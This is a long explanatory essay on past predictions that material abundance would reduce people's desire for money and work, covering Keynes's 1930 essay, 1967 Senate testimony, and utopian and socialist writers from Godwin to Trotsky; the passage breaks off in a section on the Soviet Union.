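# Predictions that material abundance would change what people want, and how they have turned out

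## What is being predicted when someone says plenty will change what people want?

For more than two centuries writers have forecast that machines would one day produce so much that people would work little, stop striving for money and live by other values. Economists, socialists, novelists and government commissions have all made some version of this forecast, and people now make it about artificial intelligence. They predict that abundance would weaken the money motive. Abundance here means that a society can supply everyone's material needs with little human labour. The money motive is the wish to gain wealth for its own sake or for the standing it brings, rather than for what it buys. Forecasters tend to explain only briefly why abundance would have this effect.

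Edward Kennedy, a US senator from Massachusetts, needed only a little more than that in June 1967, in a statement for a hearing on retirement that appears in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual* (1967). Economists, Kennedy noted, were already talking about major cuts in the working week and the working lifetime. Higher productivity and more trained workers would make it obsolete to treat work as "a major, if not the supreme, purpose of life". He added that a worker or a retired person whose income was too low would take a second job or look to the government for help. Those few lines hold four separate claims, and most forecasts of this family rest on the same four:

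1. Output: production per hour of work grows so much that far less labour could meet everyone's material needs.
2. Distribution: the gains reach most people, as pay, cheaper goods or public support.
3. Behaviour: people respond by working shorter hours and competing less hard for income.
4. Motives: people come to care less about money and work, and the moral rules that praise earning and saving lose their hold.

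Higher output makes it easier for family incomes to rise, and higher incomes make it easier to work less, but neither step is guaranteed. The United States since 1930 is the standard example. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) checks the American record against the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold in a century while the working week shrank to fifteen hours. Output per head was on course for the eightfold rise. Median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 percent a year from then to 2012, and at the average rate for the whole period it would rise only about three and a half times in a century. The average working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and then stopped falling. Friedman thinks this was mainly because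 incomes stalled, though other economists may weigh the causes differently. The forecast therefore looks right if judged only by output, but wrong if judged only by hours.

Distribution is the easiest of the four to overlook, because averages hide it. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok equates 40 percent unemployment with a three-day working week. The arithmetic is right, since sixty people working five days a week and a hundred people working three both put in 300 days of work. Tabarrok uses the comparison to argue that more leisure is a good thing, while granting that the transition could be difficult. But with 40 percent unemployment, forty of the hundred people have no wage, and whether they are at leisure or merely poor depends on what somebody else decides to do about it. Juanita Kreps, a Duke University economist who testified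 at the same hearing for which Kennedy wrote, pointed out that if all non-working time counts as leisure, the unemployed are "quite well blessed" with it.

### Why shorter hours do not prove that people want less

If working hours fall, people may have come to want money less, but hours can also change a lot while tastes stay the same.

A worker who earns 20 an hour for 40 hours takes home 800 a week. If pay doubles to 40 an hour, the worker can earn the same 800 in 20 hours, stay at 40 hours and earn 1,600, or choose something in between, such as 30 hours for 1,200. The worker is now richer and can afford more time off, and economists call the resulting tendency to work less the income effect. But an hour off now costs 40 in lost pay instead of 20, and the resulting tendency to work more is called the substitution effect.

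Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. In the textbook figure in Macmillan's *The Individual Labor Supply Curve*, pay doubles from 10 to 20 dollars an hour for two workers. One goes from 40 hours to 50 and the other from 40 to 30, and both responses are consistent with standard theory.

CORE Econ's online economics textbook *Doing the best you can* gives a fuller example. A student with a 70-day summer break is offered a shop job at 90 dollars a day, and chooses to work 36 days and take 34 free. If a stranger gives the student 1,000 dollars, the best plan becomes 39 free days. If there is no gift but the student finds a job at 130 dollars a day, the best plan becomes 30 free days. In this second case, being better off would by itself add about seven and a half free days, but the higher price of a free day takes away eleven and a half. The student works less after the gift and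 more after the pay rise, with the same preferences throughout.

The gift has only an income effect, since a free day still costs 90 dollars in lost wages. The form in which plenty arrives can therefore determine what people do with it. Higher hourly pay sets the two effects against each other, while money that people receive whether or not they work either pushes them towards leisure or leaves their hours unchanged. Workers in the twentieth century got much of their gain in pay, but a society in which machines did most of the work and everyone drew a share of the proceeds would look more like the student with the gift. A windfall (money received without working for it, such as a lottery prize or an inheritance) is therefore a better test of some forecasts than a century of rising wages.

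People also work fewer hours when they have no choice. The American working week reached its all-time low, 37.9 hours, in the recession that followed the financial crisis of 2007. Friedman records that more workers were then stuck in part-time jobs they did not want. Laura Vanderkam (2014) remarks in *The leisure revolution that never came* that such workers have plenty of leisure but find it hard to enjoy. In 1967, Kreps suspected that early retirement, too, was more a way of coping with unemployment than the use of free time that people most wanted.

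It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that wants have not changed because working hours have not. Laura Leete-Guy and Juliet Schor, writing for the Economic Policy Institute (1992), a Washington think tank, cited a survey in which 70 percent of Americans earning $30,000 or more said they would give up a day's pay each week for an extra free day. Among those earning only $20,000, 48 percent agreed. A decade earlier, very few had preferred time to income. Yet by Leete-Guy and Schor's measure, working hours had risen over the same period. If the answers were sincere, people had come to want more free time while working longer hours, which is not so strange when employers set the hours and few offer a four-day week at four-fifths pay.

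People can tell an interviewer they would take the pay cut without having to take it, so their answers call for caution. The rise in hours is also in dispute, because time diaries give different results from people's estimates of their typical week. Vanderkam cites one comparison in which people who claimed to work 75 hours or more were off by about 25 hours.

Most surveys find that most people would rather not trade current income for time. United Nations University's *Is There Public Support for Escaping Work-and-Spend?* points out that two different accounts predict this result. In one, workers choose the hours that suit their tastes. In the other, which Schor and others call work-and-spend, employers set the hours, people get used to spending what those hours bring in, and their tastes adjust. People's contentment with their present hours is therefore weak evidence about what they would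 want under another arrangement. If the work-and-spend account is right, the usual forecast may even have the order backwards, with shorter hours coming first and the change in wants following.

### Needs that growth can meet and needs it cannot

Whether abundance would reduce people's desire for more depends on what they want. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes drew a distinction between absolute and relative needs that later writers have mostly kept. People feel absolute needs, such as food and shelter, whatever others have, but they can meet relative needs only by being ahead of others. Keynes thought growth could satisfy absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would then prefer to put their energies elsewhere. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because the standard to beat rises with everyone's income. A forecast that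 the desire for money will fade therefore depends partly on how much of people's present striving serves each kind of need, and very few forecasters estimate this.

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better of it than others, so growth cannot supply it to everyone. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without clearly defining it, and economists and philosophers have since used it in several ways. In *What is a positional good?* (2025), Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that Hirsch meant something wider, namely any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly so, at least without a loss of quality. This includes status symbols, but also Old Master paintings, leadership jobs, suburban land, and holiday spots that stay unspoiled only while few people visit them. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* gives the example of Super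 Bowl tickets, which higher productivity will not provide to everyone.

The difference between the two senses matters in practice. A family may have no interest in outranking the neighbours and still want one of the two houses for sale on a quiet street near a good school. To get it, they must outbid other families, so they need to earn more than those families. If many families were in this position, people in a rich society could go on competing hard for income even though hardly any of them loved money. Hirsch described something similar in education, where having more candidates for the same few leadership jobs means that all of them study for longer. An observer who saw only the long hours and full lecture halls might well think greed was the cause.

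### Four kinds of statement that people call predictions

Not everyone who mentions a fifteen- or twenty-hour week is predicting one. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it is fair to judge it by whether that happened. For example, experts in 1970 were expecting work to gradually disappear, but Gilbert Burck wrote in the March issue of the magazine *Fortune* that "for a long time we'll probably have to work as hard as ever."

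A conditional projection is a calculation of what would follow if some assumption held. Demographers routinely publish such projections and are careful to distinguish them from predictions that the assumption will hold. According to a National Academies volume on policy models, a population projection remains valid even if its assumption proves false, unless the calculation contains an error.

In testimony in 1967, Kreps started from projected growth in American output of a little over 4 percent a year and asked what would happen if the country held output per person at its 1965 level and took all further gains as free time. By 1985, people could work 22 hours a week, or work 27 weeks a year, or retire at 38. She wrote that this was, "of course, not likely", but thought it equally improbable that workers would take no extra leisure. Her own illustration gave two-thirds of the growth to goods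 and one-third to leisure, which gave a working week of about 37 and a half hours in 1980.

Twenty-two years later, a Time magazine cover story on how Americans had run out of time recalled Senate testimony that people "could be working just 22 hours a week" by 1985. It included the other two figures but left out the condition and Kreps's opinion of it. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, warns against this in *Forecasts and projections*, which lists abbreviated claims that omit key assumptions among the things to watch for. The figures also get looser with retelling. The journalist Cara Gardner quotes the campaigner John de Graaf as saying that the US Senate "predicted" a 20-hour week by 2000, with seven to ten weeks of vacation. It is not clear that this claim comes from Kreps, whose numbers and date were different, but a reader who met it there would not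 learn that a Senate witness had called something very similar improbable.

Projections differ in how plausible their assumptions are. Jesse Ausubel and Grubler calculated that the working week might average 27 hours by 2050 if long-run trends in the industrialised countries continued, which someone could reasonably believe. Kreps based her projection on an assumption that she herself rejected.

Estimates of technical capacity make a weaker claim still, about only what production could achieve. In the 1930s the inventor Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans, each working fifty-two seven-hour days a year, could supply the basic necessities of the whole population. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* collects this and similar figures from Stuart Chase's *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), and suggests that many of them may never have been forecasts.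 Chase complained that capitalism wasted labour, and a two-hour day was a striking measure of the waste. Capacity estimates can prove correct even if people work much longer than the estimated hours. According to *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, a fifteen-hour week today would easily sustain the living standard of 1930, yet Swiss full-time workers average around 35 hours a week even after allowing for holidays.

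The last kind of claim is exhortation, a statement of what people ought to want or do. Such advice can be good or bad, but later events do not refute it. Kennedy's sentence is an example, because its full wording is that productivity and training "will-or at least, they should" make the old attitudes obsolete. He began with a forecast and changed it to advice mid-sentence. Claims about motives are especially likely to turn into advice, probably because writers tend to have hopes about what people will want.

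### How to score a forecast

Judging a prediction fairly requires knowing what the person said, by when it was supposed to happen, under what conditions, and at which of the four steps (output, distribution, behaviour, motives) it proved correct.

A prediction that gives no date is hard to prove wrong. Richard Nixon, campaigning for re-election as vice-president in 1956, looked forward to a four-day week "in the not too distant future". In later remarks, reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Why You Can’t Have a Shorter Workweek* (2017), he still held that a shorter week was inevitable but insisted that "we can't have it now". He could keep saying this indefinitely because he never named a year. Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)* describes a November 1967 article in a North Carolina newspaper that gave both a number and a year, and its prediction was wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity*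 (2025) reports OECD figures for 2024 in which the shortest national average was about 1,330 hours a year, or between 25 and 26 a week when spread over all 52 weeks.

A forecast made "barring a major war" should not count as wrong if a major war came. But a forecaster who attached a condition vague enough to excuse any failure has not predicted much.

Burck's forecast was largely right about behaviour, though slightly too gloomy. By Vanderkam's figures, average American working hours kept falling, from about 1,800 a year in 1972 to about 1,700 in 2011, but at half the earlier pace. The 1967 newspaper article is harder to judge because it also warned that all the free time it predicted might bring boredom, idleness, immorality and violence. The free time never came on the expected scale, so nobody can say whether the warning was right. Many claims about motives are in the same position. When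 a forecast is wrong about distribution or behaviour, its claims about people's values remain untested rather than proven false.

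## What did Keynes predict in 1930?

Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk to student societies in 1928, and he revised it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, after the slump had begun (Pecchi and Piga, *Revisiting Keynes*, 2008). Robert and Edward Skidelsky, in the first chapter of *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), think he wanted to persuade Cambridge undergraduates, who were looking to the Soviet Union, that capitalism would bring everyone a good life sooner.

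Keynes was more confident about some parts of the essay than others. He wrote "I would predict" about living standards, but said only that the economic problem "may be solved". On work and morals, he moved between "we shall" and something closer to hope. Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, interprets much of what Keynes wrote about leisure as hope. Judging the whole essay right or wrong ignores these differences.

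### Four to eight times richer

Keynes thought that between 2000 BC and about 1700 the living standard of ordinary people in the civilised parts of the world had never done better than double, because they invented little of importance and failed to accumulate capital. After that, compound interest took over. His illustration was the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it, and Keynes reckoned that this sum, growing at 3¼ percent a year, would by 1930 have equalled all of Britain's foreign investments, or £100,000 for every original pound. (He rounded generously, since 350 years at that rate gives about £73,000.)

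He applied the same arithmetic to the next hundred years and predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He thought capital might grow by 2 percent a year and that technical efficiency was already rising by more than 1 percent a year. He did not show how he combined the two rates, but they fit his prediction. Economists today usually estimate that 1 percent more capital per worker adds about a third of a percent to output. By that rule, his rates give growth of roughly 1.7 percent a year with a stable population, or a little over fivefold in a century. He expected "technological unemployment", his term for unemployment caused by machines, to be temporary.

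Income that grows 1.4 percent a year doubles about every 50 years, so after a century it is about four times as large, the bottom of Keynes's range. At 2.1 percent a year, it doubles about every 33 years and is about eight times as large after a century, the top of his range. The 0.7-point difference would be hard to notice from one year to the next, but over a century it makes income about twice as large.

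The United States has almost reached the top of Keynes's range, an eightfold rise. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts American output per head in 2022, after inflation, at 7.3 times its 1930 level. Output per head then grew by 2.0 percent in 2023 and 1.9 percent in 2024, according to *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Later FRED figures show growth of about 2 percent a year up to the third quarter of 2026. That brings the multiple to about 7.9, and at that pace it will pass eight in 2027. Starting from 1930 raises the multiple a little, because total output fell by 8.5 percent between 1929 and 1930, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*. Measured from 1929, the multiple is just over seven.

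Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries but is still well within the range Keynes predicted. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) uses an index of output per person that starts at 100 in 1931 and reaches 187.5 in 1961 and 515 in 2011. Output per person in 2024 was about 3.07 times its 1961 level, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United Kingdom*, which would put the index at roughly 576. Avenir Suisse gives a multiple of about six for Switzerland. These are all averages, and the typical American family has gained much less, as Friedman's figures on median income showed.

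Fabrizio Zilibotti, one of the sixteen economists, calculates in *Revisiting Keynes* that income per head grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 across up to 127 countries, weighted by population. A century of growth at that pace would raise income per head seventeenfold, far more than Keynes predicted. But this projection extends an exceptionally good half-century, and China and India account for a large part of the later growth, while Keynes was writing about Europe and North America. For the countries he had in mind, his range was about right.

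### The conditions, and one he left out

Keynes said the struggle for subsistence might be over, or nearly over, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held. The Second World War began nine years later, and the American population had nearly tripled by 2024, judging by the rise in total output (about 21-fold) and output per head (about 7.6-fold). The Skidelskys call the success of his growth forecast "a bit of a fluke", because productivity grew faster than he expected and made up for the war and the extra people.

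The failure of Keynes's two conditions, peace and a stable population, does little to excuse his failed forecast. As far as the essay shows, he set them because they would let income per head rise, and it rose anyway. The war cannot explain why people did not then cut their hours as he expected.

Near the end of the essay, Keynes named four things that would determine how quickly abundance arrived: population control, the avoidance of war and civil strife, a willingness to leave scientific questions to science, and the rate of capital accumulation. He did not mention who would own the capital. He asked the reader to suppose that "we are all of us, on the average" eight times better off, but an average can rise eightfold while some people gain little.

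Robert Solow, another of the sixteen, thinks this is a serious flaw, and that it would matter most in the world Keynes imagined. Where machines are plentiful and people already have nearly everything they want, an extra hour of work adds little to the value of output, so wages are likely to be a small share of total income. How small depends on how easily capital can replace labour. If it can do so easily enough (an elasticity of substitution greater than one), profits take a growing share of income as capital accumulates, even while wages rise. People could then live well on fifteen hours' work a week only if they also had a claim on the income from capital. Solow mentions compulsory saving, a universal dividend and larger pension funds as possible ways to provide this.

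### What the fifteen hours were for

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week to satisfy people's need to work, though many readers take it as an estimate of how much work a rich society would still require. He thought such a society would require very little, but that people would be unhappy with nothing to do, because nature had bred them for countless generations to struggle for a living. He called this inherited restlessness "the old Adam". For ages to come, he wrote, everybody would need to do some work to be contented, and three hours a day would be enough for most. Crafts reads the passage this way too, and Solow describes the fifteen hours as a concession to habit.

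Because so little work would be left, Keynes wanted people to share it as widely as possible and "spread the bread thin on the butter". He reversed the usual order of bread and butter, presumably because comfort would be plentiful and work scarce. Avenir Suisse restores the usual order when quoting him.

Keynes thought fifteen hours of work a week would be enough to content most people, but people in every rich country still work far longer. One explanation is that they want more work than that. Richard Freeman, also in *Revisiting Keynes*, argues that people go to work for company as well as pay, and notes that about 40 to 60 percent of American workers have dated someone from their office. Edmund Phelps adds that people need new problems to solve and find most of them in their careers. The Skidelskys accept some of this but doubt that it is the main reason, because in most developed countries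 more workers say they want shorter hours than longer ones.

The other explanation is that people's needs are not yet satisfied. Keynes counted absolute needs as satisfied when we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". By that definition, people who keep putting their energies into earning have not satisfied their needs, however rich they are. The claim that growth can satisfy absolute needs is therefore nearly impossible to refute unless it includes an income at which people's preference should change. Keynes wrote only that the point "may soon be reached". He supposed an eightfold rise for the sake of argument, but did not say that it would be enough or that a fourfold rise would be too little.

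### The change in morals and its date

Keynes expected that once society no longer needed people to accumulate wealth, it would stop admiring them for doing it. He was criticizing only the love of money as a possession, which he thought people would come to see as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He also thought society could then drop the customs governing the distribution of wealth that it had tolerated, however unjust, because they helped capital to grow.

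Keynes expected that many people would still "blindly pursue wealth" unless they found a substitute for it, though critics sometimes write as if he had predicted the end of greed. He also granted that relative needs might be insatiable. But he thought everyone else would no longer feel obliged "to applaud and encourage" the people who kept pursuing wealth. Widespread admiration for a billionaire who goes on accumulating would therefore count against the forecast once its date had come, but the accumulation alone would not.

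Keynes traced the pursuit of wealth to a wider habit he called purposiveness, caring more about the distant results of one's actions than about the actions themselves. He joked that the purposive man does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Almost everyone has some of this habit, and Keynes did not want people to lose it altogether, because it would "remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. Someone who already has enough but works long hours to relieve poverty elsewhere would be living by the new code. The Skidelskys complain that Keynes never asked how long the rich should put off their own ease for this reason, which is a gap in an essay that leaves out most of the world.

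At the end of 2026, Keynes's moral forecast is still not due, though many people have already called it a failure. He wrote that "for at least another hundred years" people must go on pretending that avarice is good, because it is useful. That puts the change no earlier than 2030, so *Revisiting Keynes* appeared more than twenty years too soon to declare the forecast wrong.

Keynes's "at least" sets an earliest date but no latest one, so avarice persisting in 2031 would not refute his forecast. His condition for the change gives a more useful test. He thought that ever larger groups of people would escape economic necessity, that this had "already begun", and that morals would change once the escape was general enough to alter people's duties to one another. If he was right, morals in the richest countries should already be shifting, and it is fair to look in what people say about money for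 the direction of change, if not yet its final result.

### Why he dreaded it

Keynes felt "dread" that ordinary people might have to discard, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations. He asked whether we should expect a general "nervous breakdown". The groups who had already escaped necessity dismayed him, and he gave the example of the wives of the well-to-do in England and the United States. Wealth had taken away their traditional tasks, and they no longer found it amusing to cook, clean and mend, but could find nothing more amusing to do.

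Keynes called the idle rich "our advance guard" and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously" to use their freedom well. He was still confident that "with a little more experience" people would use it better. This is the weakest step in the essay, since the only evidence he offered points the other way. He hinted at a cause when he described those who failed as having independent incomes but "no associations or duties or ties". Perhaps people who kept their ties would do better, but he did not develop the thought.

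Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in *Revisiting Keynes*, think Keynes also drew the wrong lesson about working hours from the rich of his day. English gentlemen lived off land and investments, so their wealth had only an income effect and they took a lot of leisure. People who earn high incomes through their skills also face the substitution effect. The gentlemen's example is therefore a poor guide to how much well-paid employees would work, though it may be a better guide to how much people would work if they lived off income from machines. Becker and Rayo repeat hearsay that citizens of the Gulf states, who live largely on oil revenue, work three or four hours a day, which is close to Keynes's number.

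Some people think the breakdown has now arrived. Brink Lindsey, of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Permanent Problem* that rich democracies have solved the problem of material provision and are falling apart. He cites worse mental health, fewer close friends, less marriage, more overdoses and falling trust in government. The economist Michael Strain replies in *Michael Strain thinks the struggle for subsistence and the struggle to flourish* (2026) that the American death rate from heart disease fell by 66 percent between 1970 and 2022, that the rate of violent crime has halved in three decades, and that the much poorer America of the 1850s was heading for civil war.

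Strain is right that a list of troubles does not show that wealth caused them. The troubles in Lindsey's rich democracies are also not yet a test of Keynes's fear, because he worried about people who had nothing they needed to do, and most adults in these countries still work for a living. The Skidelskys remark that today's housewife is less likely to break down from idleness than from the stress of combining a job with shopping and childcare.

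### Where his critics think he went wrong

*Revisiting Keynes* generally concludes that he was right about growth but wrong about working hours and about people ever having enough, and that he ignored distribution. Kaushik Basu (2024), in *What Keynes’ Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, also finds the growth forecast accurate and the others far off. The more interesting criticisms concern how Keynes divided up human needs.

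Robert Frank agrees with Keynes that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours. But he thinks Keynes was wrong to define relative needs as the wish to feel superior, because this made them look like a minor vice. People also judge quality by what is around them. Someone who wants a good car, without thinking about the neighbours at all, still judges it against the cars now on the road, and that standard rises as everyone gets richer. The demand for quality therefore behaves just like a demand for superiority.

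Jean-Paul Fitoussi argues that absolute needs also change, because meeting them is part of belonging to one's society, and what belonging requires changes as the society does. Strain makes a similar point with George Washington, a very rich man who died in 1799 of a throat ailment that doctors could now treat easily. Once a treatment exists, people count it as a necessity. If Frank and Fitoussi are both right, both kinds of need change, and no fixed multiple of the 1930 income could be relied on to satisfy people.

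The contributors also object to Keynes's moral judgements. Fitoussi doubts that living for the day is a better principle than caring about the future, which can at least lead people to look after later generations. Pecchi and Piga regret that Keynes ignored his teacher Alfred Marshall, who thought that the best businessmen want money chiefly as proof that they have succeeded. This is a fair defence of businessmen against the charge of avarice, but it doesn't support Keynes's forecast, because people who want money as proof of success want the standing it brings, and growth gives them no reason to stop. Friedman thinks that growth has improved morals by making societies more open, tolerant and democratic, not, as Keynes expected, by making people despise money. He also thinks that stagnant incomes could undo the gain.

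Zilibotti comes closest to defending the moral forecast, because he supplies the mechanism that Keynes left vague. In his account, a liking for leisure is partly an acquired taste. Enjoying literature or classical music takes time and effort, so people whose ancestors survived by working would be bad at leisure at first and might slowly improve. He sees hardly any sign of this improvement, and takes rising obesity to show that people use their wealth to consume more rather than better. But he allows that "we may just be learning to appreciate the good life too slowly."

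The Skidelskys accept that Keynes was mistaken about wants but still defend his ideal. They argue that needs, the objective requirements of a good and comfortable life, are finite, while wants exist only in the mind and can grow without limit. Growth will therefore never stop by itself, and people will have enough only if they choose not to want more than they need. Keynes did expect people to stop striving once their needs were met, without anyone having to decide to. But the Skidelskys overstate the case against him when they say his crucial error was to use "needs" and "wants" interchangeably, since the word "wants" hardly appears in his essay.

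They also guess that Keynes thought four to eight times the average income of 1930 would be enough because professionals then earned a little over four times as much as manual workers, and lawyers seven and a half times as much. The essay does not support this. Keynes got his range from growth rates rather than from the living standards of comfortable households.

Their main argument is that people naturally tend to want more, and that capitalism removed the restraints of custom and religion and then strengthened this tendency. Firms advertise, and people who are equal in law but unequal in income compete with one another. In free-market thinking, the idea of "enough" is an insult to ambition. Markets also put prices on more and more things, which makes them easy to compare. If this is right, Keynes's plan had a more serious fault than optimism about human nature, because he expected society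 to rely on avarice for a century and then give it up, without considering that relying on it for so long might make it harder to give up.

The Skidelskys' evidence for this is mostly illustrative. They quote Tocqueville and Adam Smith, and contrast the banker who once retired to a country estate with his successor, who buys the estate and keeps watching the stock market. They do not measure wants before and after capitalism, which would be hard to do. Their own figures also show that capitalist countries differ, with Dutch workers putting in about 1,400 hours a year in 2011 and Americans 1,800, so something narrower than capitalism must explain part of the striving. They think rich societies have become more purposive since 1930 and are now worse placed to live well than Keynes's contemporaries were. They do not judge whether people would use real leisure "wisely and agreeably and well",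 because people who spend their evenings and holidays recovering from work have not yet had the kind of leisure Keynes was writing about.

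## What did utopian and socialist writers expect plenty to do to people?

Most of the reformers, socialists and anarchists who wrote about abundance before Keynes thought people could give up avarice only after a change in ownership or government. They thought people chase money because of the kind of society they live in, so people in a richer version of the same society would go on chasing it. Their forecasts are harder to test than Keynes's, which required no such change, because a country would need both the plenty and the new arrangements.

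### Godwin and the eyes of other people

William Godwin, an English writer and the founder of philosophical anarchism, thought people buy most luxuries for show. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a nobleman asking himself for the first time how he would live if nobody could see him, and being surprised to find that vanity lay behind everything he did. In Keynes's later terms, Godwin held that absolute needs are small and nearly all others are relative.

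In the 1798 edition of *Political Justice*, Godwin estimated how little labour it would take to meet people's absolute needs. He reckoned that no more than one person in twenty in England did substantial farm work, and that farming's slack months left these workers enough time to make tools, clothes and bread as well. If a twentieth of the people could supply everyone's necessities by working ten hours a day, the whole population could do it in half an hour each. But economic historians put about a third of English workers on the land around 1800, so the half hour was several times too short, even for the life of "the most rigid simplicity" that he had in mind.

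Godwin rejected critics' objection that nobody would work if everyone could draw on a neighbour's surplus. He argued that everyone except the very poor already worked mainly for distinction, and that money was the usual way to get it. Once dress and furniture no longer won esteem, people would seek it by serving the public, and would avoid a reputation for idleness as carefully as they then avoided one for poverty. He expected even the love of fame to fade eventually, as people came to see it as a delusion and cared directly about the general good.

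Godwin insisted that people's minds had to improve before they established equality. If they imposed it too early, "each man, with unaltered appetite" would look for a chance to take more than his share. He did not rely on new institutions for this improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) explains that he expected the gradual spread of knowledge to make government unnecessary. Requiring minds to improve first makes his forecast hard to disprove, because a follower could always blame a failed experiment on people not yet being wise enough.

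### Bellamy's ranks and badges

Edward Bellamy, an American journalist, published the most detailed of these forecasts as a novel in 1888. Its narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, where his host, Dr Leete, explains the new order. The nation is the only employer. It gives every citizen the same credit each year on a non-transferable card, and normally takes back any they don't spend. Thrift is no longer a virtue, because the nation looks after everyone from birth to death, so nobody needs savings. Keynes later made the same argument about avarice.

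But in Bellamy's *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887*, Dr Leete says that human nature has not changed and that the average person still needs prizes. He says the old love of money was partly fear of want and desire for luxury, both of which a guaranteed equal income has ended. The rest, which was the stronger part in many people, was a desire for power, social position and a reputation for ability. Equal incomes do not remove those desires, so the nation has to satisfy them in some other way.

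It does so by running the economy like an army. Workers belong to one of three grades and wear a badge of iron, silver or gilt. Supervisors regrade them periodically and publish everyone's standing in the newspapers. Workers in the higher grades get first choice of tasks, and only those in the top grade can rise to high office. Anyone who is able to work and persistently refuses is put in solitary confinement on bread and water. West objects that these incentives are, if anything, too strong. He comes to accept them because nobody's livelihood depends on rank, the hours are short, and workers stop competing at forty-five.

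Later in *Looking Backward*, a preacher explains that greed died out because people's surroundings changed, without any moral rebirth. He gives two conditions, that everyone was sure of abundance and that nobody could acquire a fortune. Bellamy thus thought society had to cap personal wealth as well as produce abundance.

The preacher also says that equality has left no room for envy, which is hard to reconcile with a newspaper that prints every worker's rank. Bellamy has the managers keep the grades equal in size, so only a third of graded workers can wear the gilt badge, however well everyone works. That makes the badge a positional good. Dr Leete partly admits the difficulty when he says that nobler people despise such rivalry because it replaces admiration with envy. Bellamy abolished the money motive, as people usually understand it, but kept the desire for status beneath it.

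### Work as a want, or leisure as the aim

Karl Marx wrote very little about life after capitalism. *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on a draft programme for the German workers' party, gives his fullest account and describes two phases. In the first, the community owns the means of production, sets aside part of the product for new equipment, insurance, schools and people who cannot work, and distributes the rest to workers according to the hours they put in. A worker who puts in 40 hours might receive a certificate for 30 and exchange it for goods that took 30 hours to make. Stronger workers would still earn more, and workers with children would have less for each person in the family. Marx thought these defects were inevitable in a society that still bore, morally as well as economically, "the birthmarks of the old society".

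Marx thought society could give to each "according to his needs" only in a higher phase of communism. By then the division of labour would no longer enslave people or separate mental from physical work, production would have grown, and labour would have become "not only a means of life but life's prime want". He treated this new attitude to work as a condition of sharing by need, not a result of it, so a government could not bring about the higher phase just by handing out goods. He gave no date and did not explain why people would come to want work, but presumably it was because work would become varied and use all their abilities.

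Oscar Wilde wanted nearly the opposite. In *The Soul of Man* (1900), first published in 1891, the aim of man is "cultivated leisure", and machines do all the dull and dirty work. Wilde argued that property brings honour and titles, so ambitious people keep accumulating it long after they have more than they can use. Without private property, he thought, nobody would waste their life collecting things. He also saw that machines could make the poor poorer, since one man could own a machine that does the work of five hundred and keep what it produces while the five hundred go hungry. If the community owned the machine, he argued, everyone would gain.

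Marx and Wilde predicted different behavior. If Marx was right, people in a society of plenty would choose to work, so long hours would not count against his forecast as long as nobody needed the pay. If Wilde was right, they would mostly stop doing anything they did not enjoy. Wilde's evidence was a list of men with private means, including Byron, Shelley and Victor Hugo, who had never worked for hire and had used their freedom superbly. Keynes thought most people with independent incomes had failed to use their freedom well. Wilde's sample is worse than Keynes's because he picked men who became famous for their books, but neither writer made a systematic count.

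Wilde was also the most hostile to compulsion, and would have hated Bellamy's Boston. He thought that work done under orders was bad for the worker and bad in itself, and that an "industrial-barrack system" would make everyone less free.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist writing in the early 1890s, shared this dislike of force but had a different view of wants. He calculated that a region the size of greater Paris could keep all its people in more comfort than the middle classes then enjoyed if adults worked five hours a day from their early twenties until about fifty. He expected that once people had enough bread, they would feel the lack of pianos, telescopes and paintings more keenly, and their tastes would grow more varied. They would spend their free hours making these things together, so someone who wanted a piano would join an association of piano makers. Kropotkin partly blamed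 the failure of communist settlements in America on founders who thought supplying cloth and food was enough, then saw members quarrel over whether to buy a piano.

Kropotkin also offered evidence that people work hard without the threat of hunger. He pointed to Swiss villagers felling timber in their common forest, Russian villagers racing one another across a shared meadow, and Red Cross volunteers who stayed under fire in the war of 1870. These are real cases of unpaid work, but most were brief, and the volunteers had chosen to be there. His other main example was the freed serf, who worked "desperately" hard on his own land. That supports his claim that free people work better than forced ones, but a defender of private property could use it just as well.

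### The Soviet promise of 1961

The revolution of 1917 gave Russian communists a state in which to try this. In *Literature and Revolution* (1924), Leon Trotsky, then still a Soviet leader, took up the worry that a society without competition would turn people into a contented herd. He answered that competition would not disappear but would be "sublimated", a word he borrowed from psychoanalysis. People would form parties over a giant canal, the placing of oases in the Sahara, a new theatre or the best system of sport, and would fight for their side without any hope of profit. He considered "continual discontent" a valuable and permanent part of human personality, and predicted that the average person would rise to the level of an Aristotle, a Goethe or a Marx.

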